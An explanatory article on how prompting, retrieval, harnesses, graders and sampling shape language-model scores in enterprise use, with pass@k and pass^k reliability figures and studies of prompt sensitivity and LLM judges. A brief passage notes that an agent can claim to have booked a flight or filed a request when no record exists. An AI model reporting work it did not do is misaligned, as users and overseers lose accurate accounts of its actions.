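# Eliciting knowledge and behaviour from AI models in enterprise use, and why results depend on the prompting

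## What elicitation is and what stands between a model and its user

A language model is a program that computes which text is likely to follow a given passage. Training on very large collections of writing gives it knowledge and skills. Elicitation means drawing these out after training, through the wording of a request, documents, tools, settings or, at most, a little further training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a summary of good practice from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, lists the usual methods: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, and generating several answers and keeping the best. The Institute cites research estimating that the gains match those from using five to twenty times more computing power in training. A company that uses a model in its own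 product or work (its deployer) does much the same thing, usually without calling it elicitation.

Capability, measured performance and behaviour are easy to confuse. A capability is something a model could do under some setup. For example, an assistant that answers staff questions about parental leave may be able to work out any employee's entitlement when given the right policy. Measured performance is its score on a test in a given setup, such as 82 out of 100 on these questions in the company's current one. Behaviour is what the model tends to do, which may include guessing when the policy doesn't cover a question, where a careful HR officer would pass it on. A poor score does not prove that the model lacks the capability, and a good score is weak evidence about whether it guesses.

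The line between what a model can do and what it tends to do is blurry. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes capabilities from propensities but acknowledges that it has no precise way to tell them apart. It also uses "elicitation" in a narrower sense, to mean a procedure for finding an upper bound on what a model might achieve. The wider sense suits companies that deploy models better, because they care about tone and refusals as well as upper bounds.

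### One request through a company assistant

If an employee in Leeds types "How much parental leave do I get, and can I split it?", the model receives much more text than that question.

The system prompt comes at the top and contains the deployer's standing instructions for every conversation. In this example, it might tell the model to answer only from company policy, be brief, and send disputes to the HR team. The prompt template comes next. It is fixed text with gaps for the question, the date and the employee's country. It sets the order and labels of what the model reads, and may specify a format for the answer, such as one sentence and a clause number.

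Neither of these needs to contain any facts about leave. The facts come from retrieval, in which a search program looks through the company's document store and places the passages it finds in the context, which is everything the model can read when it produces its next output. The search might find the British leave policy and an outdated version of it. The model then has information that its training could not have given it, and a conflict to resolve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that act as well as answer, makes the same distinction, stating that prompting solves the problem of how to ask but cannot supply missing knowledge.

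The context also describes tools, which are programs the model can call, including what each one does and what inputs it needs. One tool looks up an employee's start date, and another files a leave request. Without the look-up tool, the model can only quote the general rule. A setting called reasoning effort controls how much the model writes to itself before it answers or acts. At a low setting, the model may answer from whichever passage comes first, while a higher setting leaves room to compare the two versions of the policy and notice the dates.

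The model runs only at this point, and its output may be an answer or a request for a tool. The harness, the software around the model that many authors call a scaffold, reads that output, runs any requested tool, adds the result to the context, runs the model again and decides when to stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts every step in this loop as a harness decision, including how the software handles malformed output and shortens a context that has grown too long. In this usage, an "agent" is the model and the harness together.

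In daily use the chain ends with the employee, but in a test it ends with a grader, the rule, test program, person or other model that decides whether the output is correct. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. The choice of grader therefore matters. If an assistant reports that it has filed a leave request, a grader that reads only the last message would pass it, while one that queries the HR records might fail it.

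Real setups are larger than this one. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built a test of 507 office tasks in five simulated businesses. One of them is an IT and HR help desk at a consulting firm, with 1,747 words of policy, nine knowledge-base documents, 18 backend systems and 27 tools. In a typical task, an employee asks to join their remaining onboarding courses. The assistant has to check which courses the employee already has, add only the missing ones, and keep the ticket pending until the employee completes them. A program then checks the records for duplicate enrolments or a ticket closed too early.

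### Why the same request gets different answers

A model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Suppose that after "You can take" the model gives "sixteen" a probability of 90% and "eighteen" 6%. In about six runs out of a hundred, the software will pick "eighteen", and the rest of the answer will build on it. A setting called temperature raises or lowers the odds of the less likely tokens. Software can also pick the most likely token every time, which removes the random choice, though small differences in how computers round numbers can still produce different answers.

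Chance moves a total score less on a large test than on a small one. *Jais 3* (2026), the developers' report on a family of Arabic-centred models, ran each model three times on every benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and changed only the random seed. Almost 90% of the results moved by less than one point, and the exceptions tended to be small benchmarks, such as one with 100 questions. Single answers can still vary when the total is stable, because over thousands of questions the answers that flip from right to wrong roughly cancel those that flip the other way. An employee who asks one question gets a single answer, which may be wrong by chance.

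Chance also explains only part of the instability. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), which measures the choices models make, separates variation across runs of an identical prompt from variation across prompts that differ in seemingly irrelevant details. A team that only repeats its test prompt word for word learns nothing about the effect of rewording it.

### What a score measures

All of this fits into one relation:

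score = f(model, elicitation, tasks, grader)

Elicitation here covers everything from the system prompt to the harness, and f stands for running the test and counting the successes. Because the model's outputs are sampled, a single run gives a noisy estimate of the score. Zhang and colleagues use a shorter notation, B(M, H), for the benchmark score of model M with harness H. They cite a case in which changing only the harness raised a model's score from 69.7% to 77.0%.

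People nevertheless quote such numbers as if only the model had produced them. Zhang and colleagues find that people read the same figure as a property of the model, as a sign of the field's progress, or as a property of the agent that a company is thinking of deploying. They argue that only the last reading is well defined. Even that reading holds only if the company deploys the agent in the tested form and on similar tasks. A published score from someone else's harness, documents and grader is at best a rough guide to how the leave assistant will perform.

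The elicitation gap follows from the relation. Hold the model, the tasks and the grader fixed, and let only the setup e vary:

gap(e) = highest score under any available setup − score under e

If the leave assistant scores 82% today and 93% once someone has cleared the outdated policies out of the document store, the gap was at least 11 points. Nobody can try every setup, so a measured gap is always a lower bound. Supplying a document stretches the word "elicitation", since the knowledge was never in the model, but the better setup draws out the model's ability to use the document. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have repeatedly drawn previously hidden abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. Until those abilities were found, the models' scores did not show the gap.

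Which methods are "available" depends on the user's access to the model, resources and skill. A company that rents a model through an outside provider may be able to change little besides its prompts and documents. Someone who holds the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, can also train it further. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of a performance gap. So few numbers can hardly hold much new knowledge, which suggests that most of the recovered ability was already in the model. The same model can therefore have a different gap for a deployer, a well-funded laboratory and a criminal with some technical skill.

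Even after thorough elicitation, a model's score may not reflect what it can do. METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, warned in its 2024 guidelines that the score may be too low if an easily fixable weakness never shows up as a specific failure, or too high if evaluators dismiss a real failure as a glitch.

### Ceiling, typical result and floor

Safety evaluators want to know the most that a skilled and patient user could get out of the model, because they worry that a weak test will miss a dangerous ability that someone else later finds. The EU's code of practice for AI now pushes developers the same way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use elicitation that is at least state-of-the-art and that matches both the abilities of potential misusers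 and the model's expected use.

A buyer choosing a model for the leave assistant needs to know the typical result in this deployment, with these policies and this system prompt, so that number is of little use to them. The operator, who is responsible for the assistant when it runs unsupervised, asks about the floor, meaning what it gets right every time.

Three measures correspond to these questions. Pass@1 is the chance of success on one try, pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k tries, and pass^k is the chance that all k tries succeed. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, interprets them as expected performance, capability and reliability respectively, and finds that pass^3 scores are a third to a half of pass@3 scores. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. At 95% per try, the chance of at least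 one success in four tries is 99.999%, while the chance that all four succeed is about 81%.

| Success per try (pass@1) | At least one in 4 (pass@4) | All 4 (pass^4) | All 20 (pass^20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 6% | about 0% |
| 75% | 99.6% | 32% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 99.999% | 81% | 36% |
| 99% | nearly 100% | 96% | 82% |

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calls pass^k the true measure of readiness for agents that work without a person in the loop. In its example, a flight-rebooking agent that succeeds 70% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but a 34.3% chance of succeeding all three times. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k where users expect consistency. But one success among several tries is useful only if somebody can recognise it. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question gives a pass@4 of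 94%, but the user still can't tell which guess is right. A programmer can run the tests on four candidate fixes and keep the one that works, but an employee with four different answers about parental leave has no way to pick the right one.

With C successes in N runs, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the unbiased estimate of pass@k as 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k). This is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success. For two successes in ten runs and k = 4, it is 1 − 70/210, or 67%. Putting the observed 20% success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 59%, and this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

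Pass@k is also a ceiling only for repeated tries under one setup. If retrieval never fetched a company's leave policy, more tries will not produce it, except by a lucky guess. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) deals with this by adding a second parameter, T, the number of rounds in which the agent may interact with its environment. At T = 0 the model has only what it remembers, and resampling could not have produced any of the gains that appear as T grows. The *Hierarchical Statistical Framework* warns that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model could do after further training.

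The formulas also assume that every task is equally hard, which is not true of real tasks. Imagine two assistants that both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first gets the same half of the questions right every time, and the second has an even chance on every question. Over four tries, the first has a pass@4 and a pass^4 of 50% each, while the second has a pass@4 of 94% and a pass^4 of 6%. An operator can still use the first by sending the questions it gets wrong to HR. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure that distinguishes the two. They take each task's success rate p, compute (2p − 1)², and average over the tasks, which gives the first assistant 1 and the second 0. Across 15 models and a wider set of such measures, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

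The gap appears on easy questions too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that most people can answer, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants of a family. The test runs without tools or a harness, so the errors come from the models themselves. However, the set is weighted towards known weaknesses, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one recent model had failed. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports significant progress on the test within six months.

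Li and colleagues tested models on office tasks, which are closer to what an operator faces. They gave every model the same system prompts and tools and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single tries and Kimi-K3, a model with openly available parameters, on 57.4%, a gap of about 9 percentage points. Opus 5 completed 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 tries and Kimi-K3 only 17.6%, a gap of about 30 points. A buyer who compared only the single-try rates might well choose Kimi-K3 because it is cheaper, and would miss this larger gap in reliability. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, completed about 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 tries and about 11% of them every time.

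The same figures show that Opus 5's success rate varied widely between tasks. If it had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would have passed all 20 tries on about 0.03% of them. It did so on almost half, so its failures must be concentrated in the rest. A list of the tasks in each group is therefore more useful to an operator than the average. Even 20 passes in a row don't guarantee that an agent will always succeed, because an agent with a 90% chance of passing a task will pass it 20 times in a row about 12% of the time.

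## Wording, format and grading

If the HR team changes one line of the leave assistant's prompt template from "Answer the employee's question" to "Please answer the question below", some of the answers will change even though the task is the same. Prompt sensitivity is how much results vary with the wording or format of the prompt for the same task. Researchers disagree about how large it is, partly because some measured differences can come from a crude grader rather than from the model's answers.

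### How rewording flips an answer

The model gives every candidate for the next token a score, and these scores determine the probabilities. The choice between two candidates depends on the gap between their scores. This gap is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the gap is m, the higher-scoring candidate has a share of 1 / (1 + e^−m) of their combined probability.

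Imagine that the assistant is about to write either "sixteen" or "eighteen", and that the new wording lowers the log-odds of "sixteen" by 0.4.

| Log-odds of "sixteen" before | Chance of "sixteen" before | Log-odds after | Chance of "sixteen" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | −0.2 | 45% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 3.6 | 97.3% |

If the software always picks the likelier token, the answer changes to "eighteen" on every run in the close case and never changes in the clear one. If it samples, the edit raises the share of runs that give "eighteen" from 45% to 55% in the close case and from 1.8% to 2.7% in the clear one. The questions at risk from such an edit are therefore those where the two answers were almost equally likely beforehand.

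Two groups looked inside models in 2026 to find out where these shifts come from. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treated the model as a mathematical function. Its input is the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the model, and its output is the log-probability of the next token. For two prompts that are close together, a standard approximation gives a limit on how far the output can move:

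change in log-probability ≤ steepness of the function × distance between the two prompts' internal states

An image classifier mostly brings pictures of the same kind of object closer together as they pass through its layers, which keeps the distance between their internal states small. Liu and Chu found the opposite in language models. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between two prompts with the same meaning grew from almost nothing in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The function became less steep, but not enough to offset this, so the limit on how much the answers could differ rose. A higher limit allows the answers to differ more but does not make them do so. For more direct evidence, Liu and Chu forced the two internal states to match at a chosen layer, and sensitivity fell. That supports their account, although the outputs of later layers would be expected to be more similar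 once those layers receive the same input.

They also found that, in the largest model they tested, typing errors changed the internal state most, followed by stray spaces, punctuation and capitals, and then by synonyms. Reordering the words changed it more than replacing one of them. They explain the effect of typing errors by saying that a misspelt word breaks into different tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens unchanged. However, none of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, and some were as old as GPT-2, so this ranking may not hold for the models companies use now.

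Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied 50 open models, some with more than 70 billion parameters. They split the log-odds of the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words. In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither means alone. To measure the effect of such a pair, they masked words and calculated

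effect = v(both words) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

where v is the log-odds of the correct answer. They then repeated this under five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. In one example, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" was enough to make a model give the wrong answer to a question about which animal does not lay eggs.

When the answer changed between two templates, about half of the important contributions switched between supporting the correct answer and opposing it, and fewer than 7% stayed roughly the same. Even when the answer did not change, most contributions were unstable, but their shifts cancelled out or were too small to affect it. A team that gets the same answer with two wordings therefore can't assume that a third will also produce it.

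Qin and colleagues found less of this instability in instruction-tuned models than in the raw models they came from, and less in larger models than in smaller ones of the same series. It was also lower in models that use all their parameters for every token than in "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of them for each token. Adding one worked example to the prompt also reduced it. But these four factors mainly stabilised the contributions of small groups of words. Contributions that depended on many words at once stayed unstable, which is a reason for caution with questions that depend on several conditions, such as those about leave rules that combine length of service, country and contract type.

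### The early findings

The best-known figure comes from Melanie Sclar and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that accuracy could differ by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, describes the format changes as purely superficial, such as separators, capitals and spacing. The figure is a maximum, reached with an unlucky combination of model, task and format, so it is a poor guide to a typical case. Other work from 2024 found large effects from ordinary paraphrases. Sadrieh cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B Chat, and a study of 20 models and 39 tasks in which paraphrases changed the models' ranking.

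Many tests show the model a few solved examples before the real question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character separating these examples, trying 30 punctuation marks and other symbols. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from history to mathematics, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. The researchers could put any of the three models at the top of the ranking by choosing the separator.

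Su and colleagues found that a larger model was no steadier. On a test of common sense, the gap between the best and worst of 30 scores was 40 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 29.1 for the 8-billion-parameter one. This seems to contradict Qin and colleagues, who found that size helps, but they measured how much the contributions inside the model changed. Su and colleagues measured the gap in scores, which a single bad separator can widen.

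That seems to have happened with GPT-4o. Its MMLU score ranged from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?", a spread of 45.6 points. Its average over all the separators was 69.3%, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average) of 8.8 points, so the worst score was about four standard deviations below the average. Someone who picked a separator at random would usually have lost far less than 45 points, but would not have known beforehand that the question mark did so badly. Su and colleagues found a simple remedy. Telling Qwen2.5 7B in the prompt which separator to expect raised its score by 14.2 points.

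All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. A spread between scores also does not show whether the model gave a wrong answer or gave the right one in a form that the scoring software did not recognise.

### How much of the spread comes from the grader

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of the reported sensitivity was of the second kind. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, which included multiple-choice science questions, mathematics, short factual questions and questions about stories. For each benchmark, GPT-4o wrote 12 templates that varied the instruction and the answer format but not the task. The software always picked the most likely token.

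They then graded the models in two ways, with traditional methods and with an LLM judge. For multiple-choice tests, the traditional method checks which option the model gives the highest probability as the next text instead of grading a written answer, even if the model would have started with "The correct answer is". For questions with free-form answers, rule-based software extracts an answer and compares it with the expected one. The LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the correct answer and the model's response and decided whether the two answers meant the same.

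On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B scored between 25% and 90% under the traditional method, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Under the LLM judge, it averaged 90% with a standard deviation of half a point, so the model could answer most of the questions correctly whichever template was used.

Rankings also became steadier. Hua and colleagues measured how closely the models' rankings matched between templates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average match rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge. On GPQA Diamond, a much harder science test, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so the choice of template could still reorder similar models.

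A carefully written rule-based grader can do just as well. For the mathematics benchmark, the software simplified expressions and checked whether they were equal, so it would accept "1/2" for "0.5". The match between rankings was 0.96 with both these rules and the judge. The leave assistant's grader needs the same care. If the expected answer is "16 weeks" and the grader looks for that exact text, a template that encourages full sentences may produce "sixteen weeks" and lose marks. The team would then blame the template for a fault in the grader.

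Strict grading is sometimes right, though. If the assistant's output goes to a payroll program that accepts only a number, "sixteen weeks" is a failure, even if a more lenient grader would accept it. A test should accept the answers that the next program or person can use.

The newer models in this study were steady on average. When the judge graded the answers, GPT-4.1-mini's score on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of about half a point. But it answered 96% of the questions correctly, so not many of its choices can have been close. GPT-4o also wrote all the templates as fluent requests, so the result is only weak evidence of how typing errors or strange separators affect scores.

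### Judges have prompts too

An LLM judge is itself a prompted language model, so it may bring back some of the instability it was supposed to remove. Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge and got almost the same scores. They also found that the judge's decisions closely matched those of human graders. This is good evidence for using LLM judges when the judge is given the correct answer and only needs to compare. Many companies give judges harder tasks, such as rating how clear or helpful an answer is.

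Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges, including several recent ones, on 880 items that people had already labelled. The judges had to decide whether a statement was true, rate a summary's coherence from one to five, choose the passage more relevant to a query, or choose the better of two responses. Each item came with two differently worded instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", which both required a yes or a no.

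A judge can also disagree with itself when nothing has changed. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore ran each instruction twice and calculated

cost of rewording = agreement between two runs of the same wording − agreement between the two wordings

On average, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points on coherence, 5.7 on factual accuracy, 4.5 on preference and 3.4 on relevance. Bellibatlu and colleagues had set 2 points as the threshold for a practically meaningful drop. After allowing for the resemblance between models from the same developer, they could be confident that the drop exceeded this threshold only for coherence and factual accuracy.

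| Judge | Coherence, same wording twice | Coherence, reworded | Factual accuracy, same wording twice | Factual accuracy, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.2% | 84.0% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.4% | 83.2% | 99.2% | 94.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.6% | 73.6% | 99.0% | 96.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.4% | 64.4% | 99.4% | 89.2% |

Llama 4 Scout has the widest gap in the table. It gave the same coherence rating 97.4% of the time when the instruction was repeated, but only 64.4% of the time when the instruction changed. Some extra variation is expected because a five-point scale has more boundaries between ratings than a yes-or-no question. But coherence still had the largest drop in consistency when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the scale to two values, so the number of points can't be the whole reason.

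These figures measure consistency, not accuracy, so a judge that makes the same mistake under both wordings still gets a perfect score. Independent reviewers did not check that every pair of instructions calls for exactly the same judgement, so some of the loss may reflect real differences in meaning. The results are compatible with the steady averages that Hua and colleagues saw, because verdicts that change in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

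Verdicts are especially unreliable when the responses being compared are close in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) used two older OpenAI models as judges, asking them 50 times which response was better in each of 29 pairs, chosen so that both responses were good. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts went against its own majority. A second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases, though only 20 were tested (ten questions with two judges). Yagubyan calculated that it took an average of 11 verdicts for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. Pairs with an obvious winner would need fewer.

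A company that compares two versions of its assistant should therefore keep the judge's instructions fixed. If it has to change them, it can have the judge grade the same saved answers under both the old and new instructions to see how much of the difference comes from the judge.

### Steady averages and changing answers

Even with good grading, rewording can change many individual answers without changing the average, and so can chance. Hua and colleagues had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates. A question counted as stable if the model was right under every template or wrong under every template. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions were stable for Gemma 2. On GPQA Diamond, only 52% were stable, so rewording changed the outcome at least once for nearly half of them. Across all six benchmarks, 73% were stable.

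Hua and colleagues regard these numbers as evidence of stability, which is reasonable for someone who wants a total score or a ranking. The changes matter more to an employee with a single question. The log-odds example also predicts the low figure for GPQA, since a model will have more close calls on questions that are hard for it.

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured the same thing with many more repetitions. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini all 198 GPQA Diamond questions, repeating each question 100 times per prompt. One prompt started with "Please answer the following question" and another with "I order you to answer the following question".

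Politeness made no significant difference to GPT-4o's overall result, but it made a large difference on some individual questions. The success rate on one question differed by 63 percentage points between the two prompts, and on another it differed by 61 points in the opposite direction. Meincke and colleagues listed the ten largest differences in each direction, and all twenty were at least 22 points. They did not correct for comparing so many questions, so a few of the smaller differences might be due to chance, but a gap of 60 points over 100 runs per prompt is far too large to be explained that way.

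A general rule such as "be polite to the model" is of little use, because the polite prompt helped on some questions and hurt on others, unpredictably. GPT-4o-mini did show one significant difference in overall score, 6.6 points, but only under the grading rule that counted a question as correct if the model got it right in most of its 100 runs.

Another change, removing the formatting instruction from the standard prompt, affected consistency more than typical accuracy. When Meincke and colleagues did this, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right in all 100 runs fell by 8.6 percentage points, and GPT-4o-mini's share fell by 12.1. The share each model got right in most runs hardly changed. A team that ran each prompt only once per question might therefore have concluded that the formatting instruction had no effect. These were not the strongest models even when the report came out, and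 the questions are meant to be hard for specialists, so the size of the effects won't carry over to an ordinary HR question on a current model.

Sadrieh put a number on how far the effect of a template depends on the question. Suppose template A gets the first question right and the second wrong, and template B does the reverse. Both score 50%, and neither is better. The difference lies entirely in which template meets which question, and statisticians call this an interaction. In tests of four models from two families, the interaction between template and example accounted for 54% of the variability in results on individual examples. It exceeded 70% on two language tasks, one about whether one statement follows from another and one about whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. A single template was rarely the best or the worst on every example. (How to separate such effects in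 a company's own test is a matter of test design.)

Liu and Chu seem to have found something different, because in most of their models the template explained more of the variation in the next token's raw score than the question did. But the answer depends on how the scores of different tokens compare. If a template raises the scores of "sixteen" and "eighteen" by the same amount, the answer stays the same. A template can therefore have a large overall effect on scores and still change answers mainly through its interaction with particular questions.

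The interaction limits what a deployer can gain by searching for one best wording, since the template that does best on average may still do worse than others on many of the questions employees ask. Sadrieh tried to reduce the problem through training. When a model learns from several phrasings of a task at once, two phrasings can push the same parameter in opposite directions. This happened for 57% of the parameters, and simple averaging cancelled about a fifth of the total push. When Sadrieh retrained all of a model's parameters, two methods that resolve these conflicts before each update nearly halved the variation on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. Other training methods raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce this variation. A company that rents its model usually can't retrain it in this way and will have to test several wordings instead.

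### Humanity's First Exam

GPQA is deliberately hard, so unstable results on it might be weak evidence about simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google released in November 2026, tests current models on easy questions. Besides the gap between single tries and consistent success described earlier, its detailed results show where models fail and how far wording can explain the failures.

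Kelly and colleagues began with AI mistakes that people had shared on social media, and used them to list the basic skills involved, such as counting objects, following a rule or naming colours. They then wrote new questions for each skill, such as how many coffee mugs in an image have no steam rising from them, or what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each question in the final set received three variations, which changed the wording, the objects or the layout but kept the same logic. This produced 136 families of four questions. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 79 families combine text with an image and 57 are text only. Google keeps 432 of the 544 prompts private so that developers can't train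 on them.

The main measure is family pass^4. A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best results, with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on family pass^4. The top five models all solved every family at least once in four tries, but their family pass^4 scores went as low as 80.5%, for Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on family pass^4, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

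GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are concentrated, like those of Claude Opus 5 on the office tasks. If it had the same chance of passing every prompt, it would pass only about 70% of families, so most of its errors must fall in the roughly ten families it failed. Rojas points out that an agent with a single-try success rate of 96% to 98% can still fail most long tasks, because small errors add up. At 97% per step, an agent would fail more than half of 23-step tasks if every step carried the same risk. Because the risk is concentrated in certain kinds of question, an agent should do better than this on long tasks made up of the safe kinds, and worse on those that often include the risky kinds.

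The score does not show how much of the inconsistency comes from the way a question is phrased. Four tries at an identical prompt test for random variation, and the four versions test for changes in wording, but the versions may also differ in their objects or layout. A model that counts four mugs correctly and seven incorrectly may be worse at counting to seven.

People also get some of these questions wrong. At least three of four human raters answered each starting question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal. The best models score higher on a single attempt, but their scores cover all the variations as well as the starting questions. A single attempt doesn't measure how often a person would get all 16 right.

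Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, while 58% of the prompts include an image. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. Kelly and colleagues also found that letting the models reason for longer helped with text and with manipulating symbols, but far less with visual perception. One likely reason is that a model can reread a sentence or check a sum in writing, but more writing does not correct a detail it misread in the picture. A higher effort setting may make the leave assistant more consistent when it works from typed policies, but if it has to read a photographed medical certificate, the company would probably do better to ask for the dates in a form.

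## Roles, examples, length limits and reasoning effort

The company could open the leave assistant's system prompt with "You are an expert in employment law", add two sample answers, ask for step-by-step reasoning, cap replies at 100 words and raise the reasoning effort. These changes go beyond rewording because they tell the model how to work. They leave the model's parameters unchanged but affect which tokens are likely to come next. Many also change how much the model writes before it commits to an answer. Each new token takes another pass through the parameters, so writing more beforehand means more computation goes into the answer.

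### Worked examples

A model that reads a few solved examples tends to continue their pattern. Google's *Prompt design strategies* demonstrates this with two explanations of how snow forms. When the prompt only asked for the best explanation, the model picked the longer one. When the prompt also included two solved examples in which the shorter explanation was chosen, the model picked the shorter one. The examples weren't about snow, but they showed that "best" meant shorter in this task.

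Conventions like this are often easier to show than to describe. Two sample answers, each a single sentence with a clause number, might set the leave assistant's format better than a paragraph of rules.

In 2022, researchers found that models solved more problems when the prompt included worked solutions. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) repeated the comparison on stronger models and found that worked solutions no longer improved their reasoning. The stronger models tended to ignore the reasoning they were shown and mainly copied the output format. Weaker models may still benefit from the examples.

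Vendors give different advice on examples. Google recommends always including them, but warns that with too many the model may fit its answers to them too closely. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* describes examples as one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure, and says a few good ones improve accuracy. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* favours shorter prompts for the older GPT-5.6. In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding tests, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut token use by 41–66%. OpenAI advises trimming repeated instructions and tool descriptions as well as examples, so these figures don't isolate the effect of examples. It still recommends keeping any example that encodes a product requirement or corrects a measured fault.

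### "Think step by step"

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, explains why a short phrase can produce reasoning. After its author added a request to explain the answer, the model began its reply with a sentence about breaking the problem down. It then generated the steps, known as a chain of thought, by ordinary next-word prediction.

Suppose an employee who started on 3 March asks on 15 September whether they have the 26 weeks' service a policy requires. If the model answers at once, it has to count the weeks and apply the rule in a single prediction of "yes" or "no". If it first writes that the period is 28 weeks, that figure becomes part of the context, and the model then only has to compare 28 with 26.

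The prompt "Let's think step by step" became well known in 2022, but later tests were less encouraging. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) found a gain of at most 2.78 percentage points, on a test of arithmetic reasoning, and even that could easily have been due to chance. Accuracy hardly changed even where the prompt made answers much longer. *QuantumBench* (2025) tried the phrase on ten models without built-in reasoning, using quantum science questions. Models that lacked the basic ability gained little, and the longer answers cost more.

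*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a later report from the Wharton group that produced *Prompting Science Report 1*, reached a similar conclusion. According to Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights*, chain-of-thought prompting modestly improved the average performance of models without built-in reasoning, but made their answers more variable. Models that already reason gained only marginally and took 20–80% longer. The added variability matters to an operator who needs the right answer every time.

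The decline probably happened because developers now train models to write out their reasoning before they answer, so the models already do what the phrase requests. Anthropic now treats the technique as a fallback for when a model's reasoning is switched off. It warns that several current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, may refuse prompts that ask them to write out their reasoning. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* adds that such prompts can trigger a safeguard, causing more requests to fall back to an older model. A company that left "show your thinking" in its system prompt could therefore get answers from an older model than the one it is paying for.

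Anthropic finds that a general request to think thoroughly often works better than a hand-written list of steps. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* also recommends describing the desired result and letting the model decide how to reach it, unless the product requires particular steps. The leave assistant may well require them, for example if it must check the employee's country before it quotes any policy.

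### Expert roles

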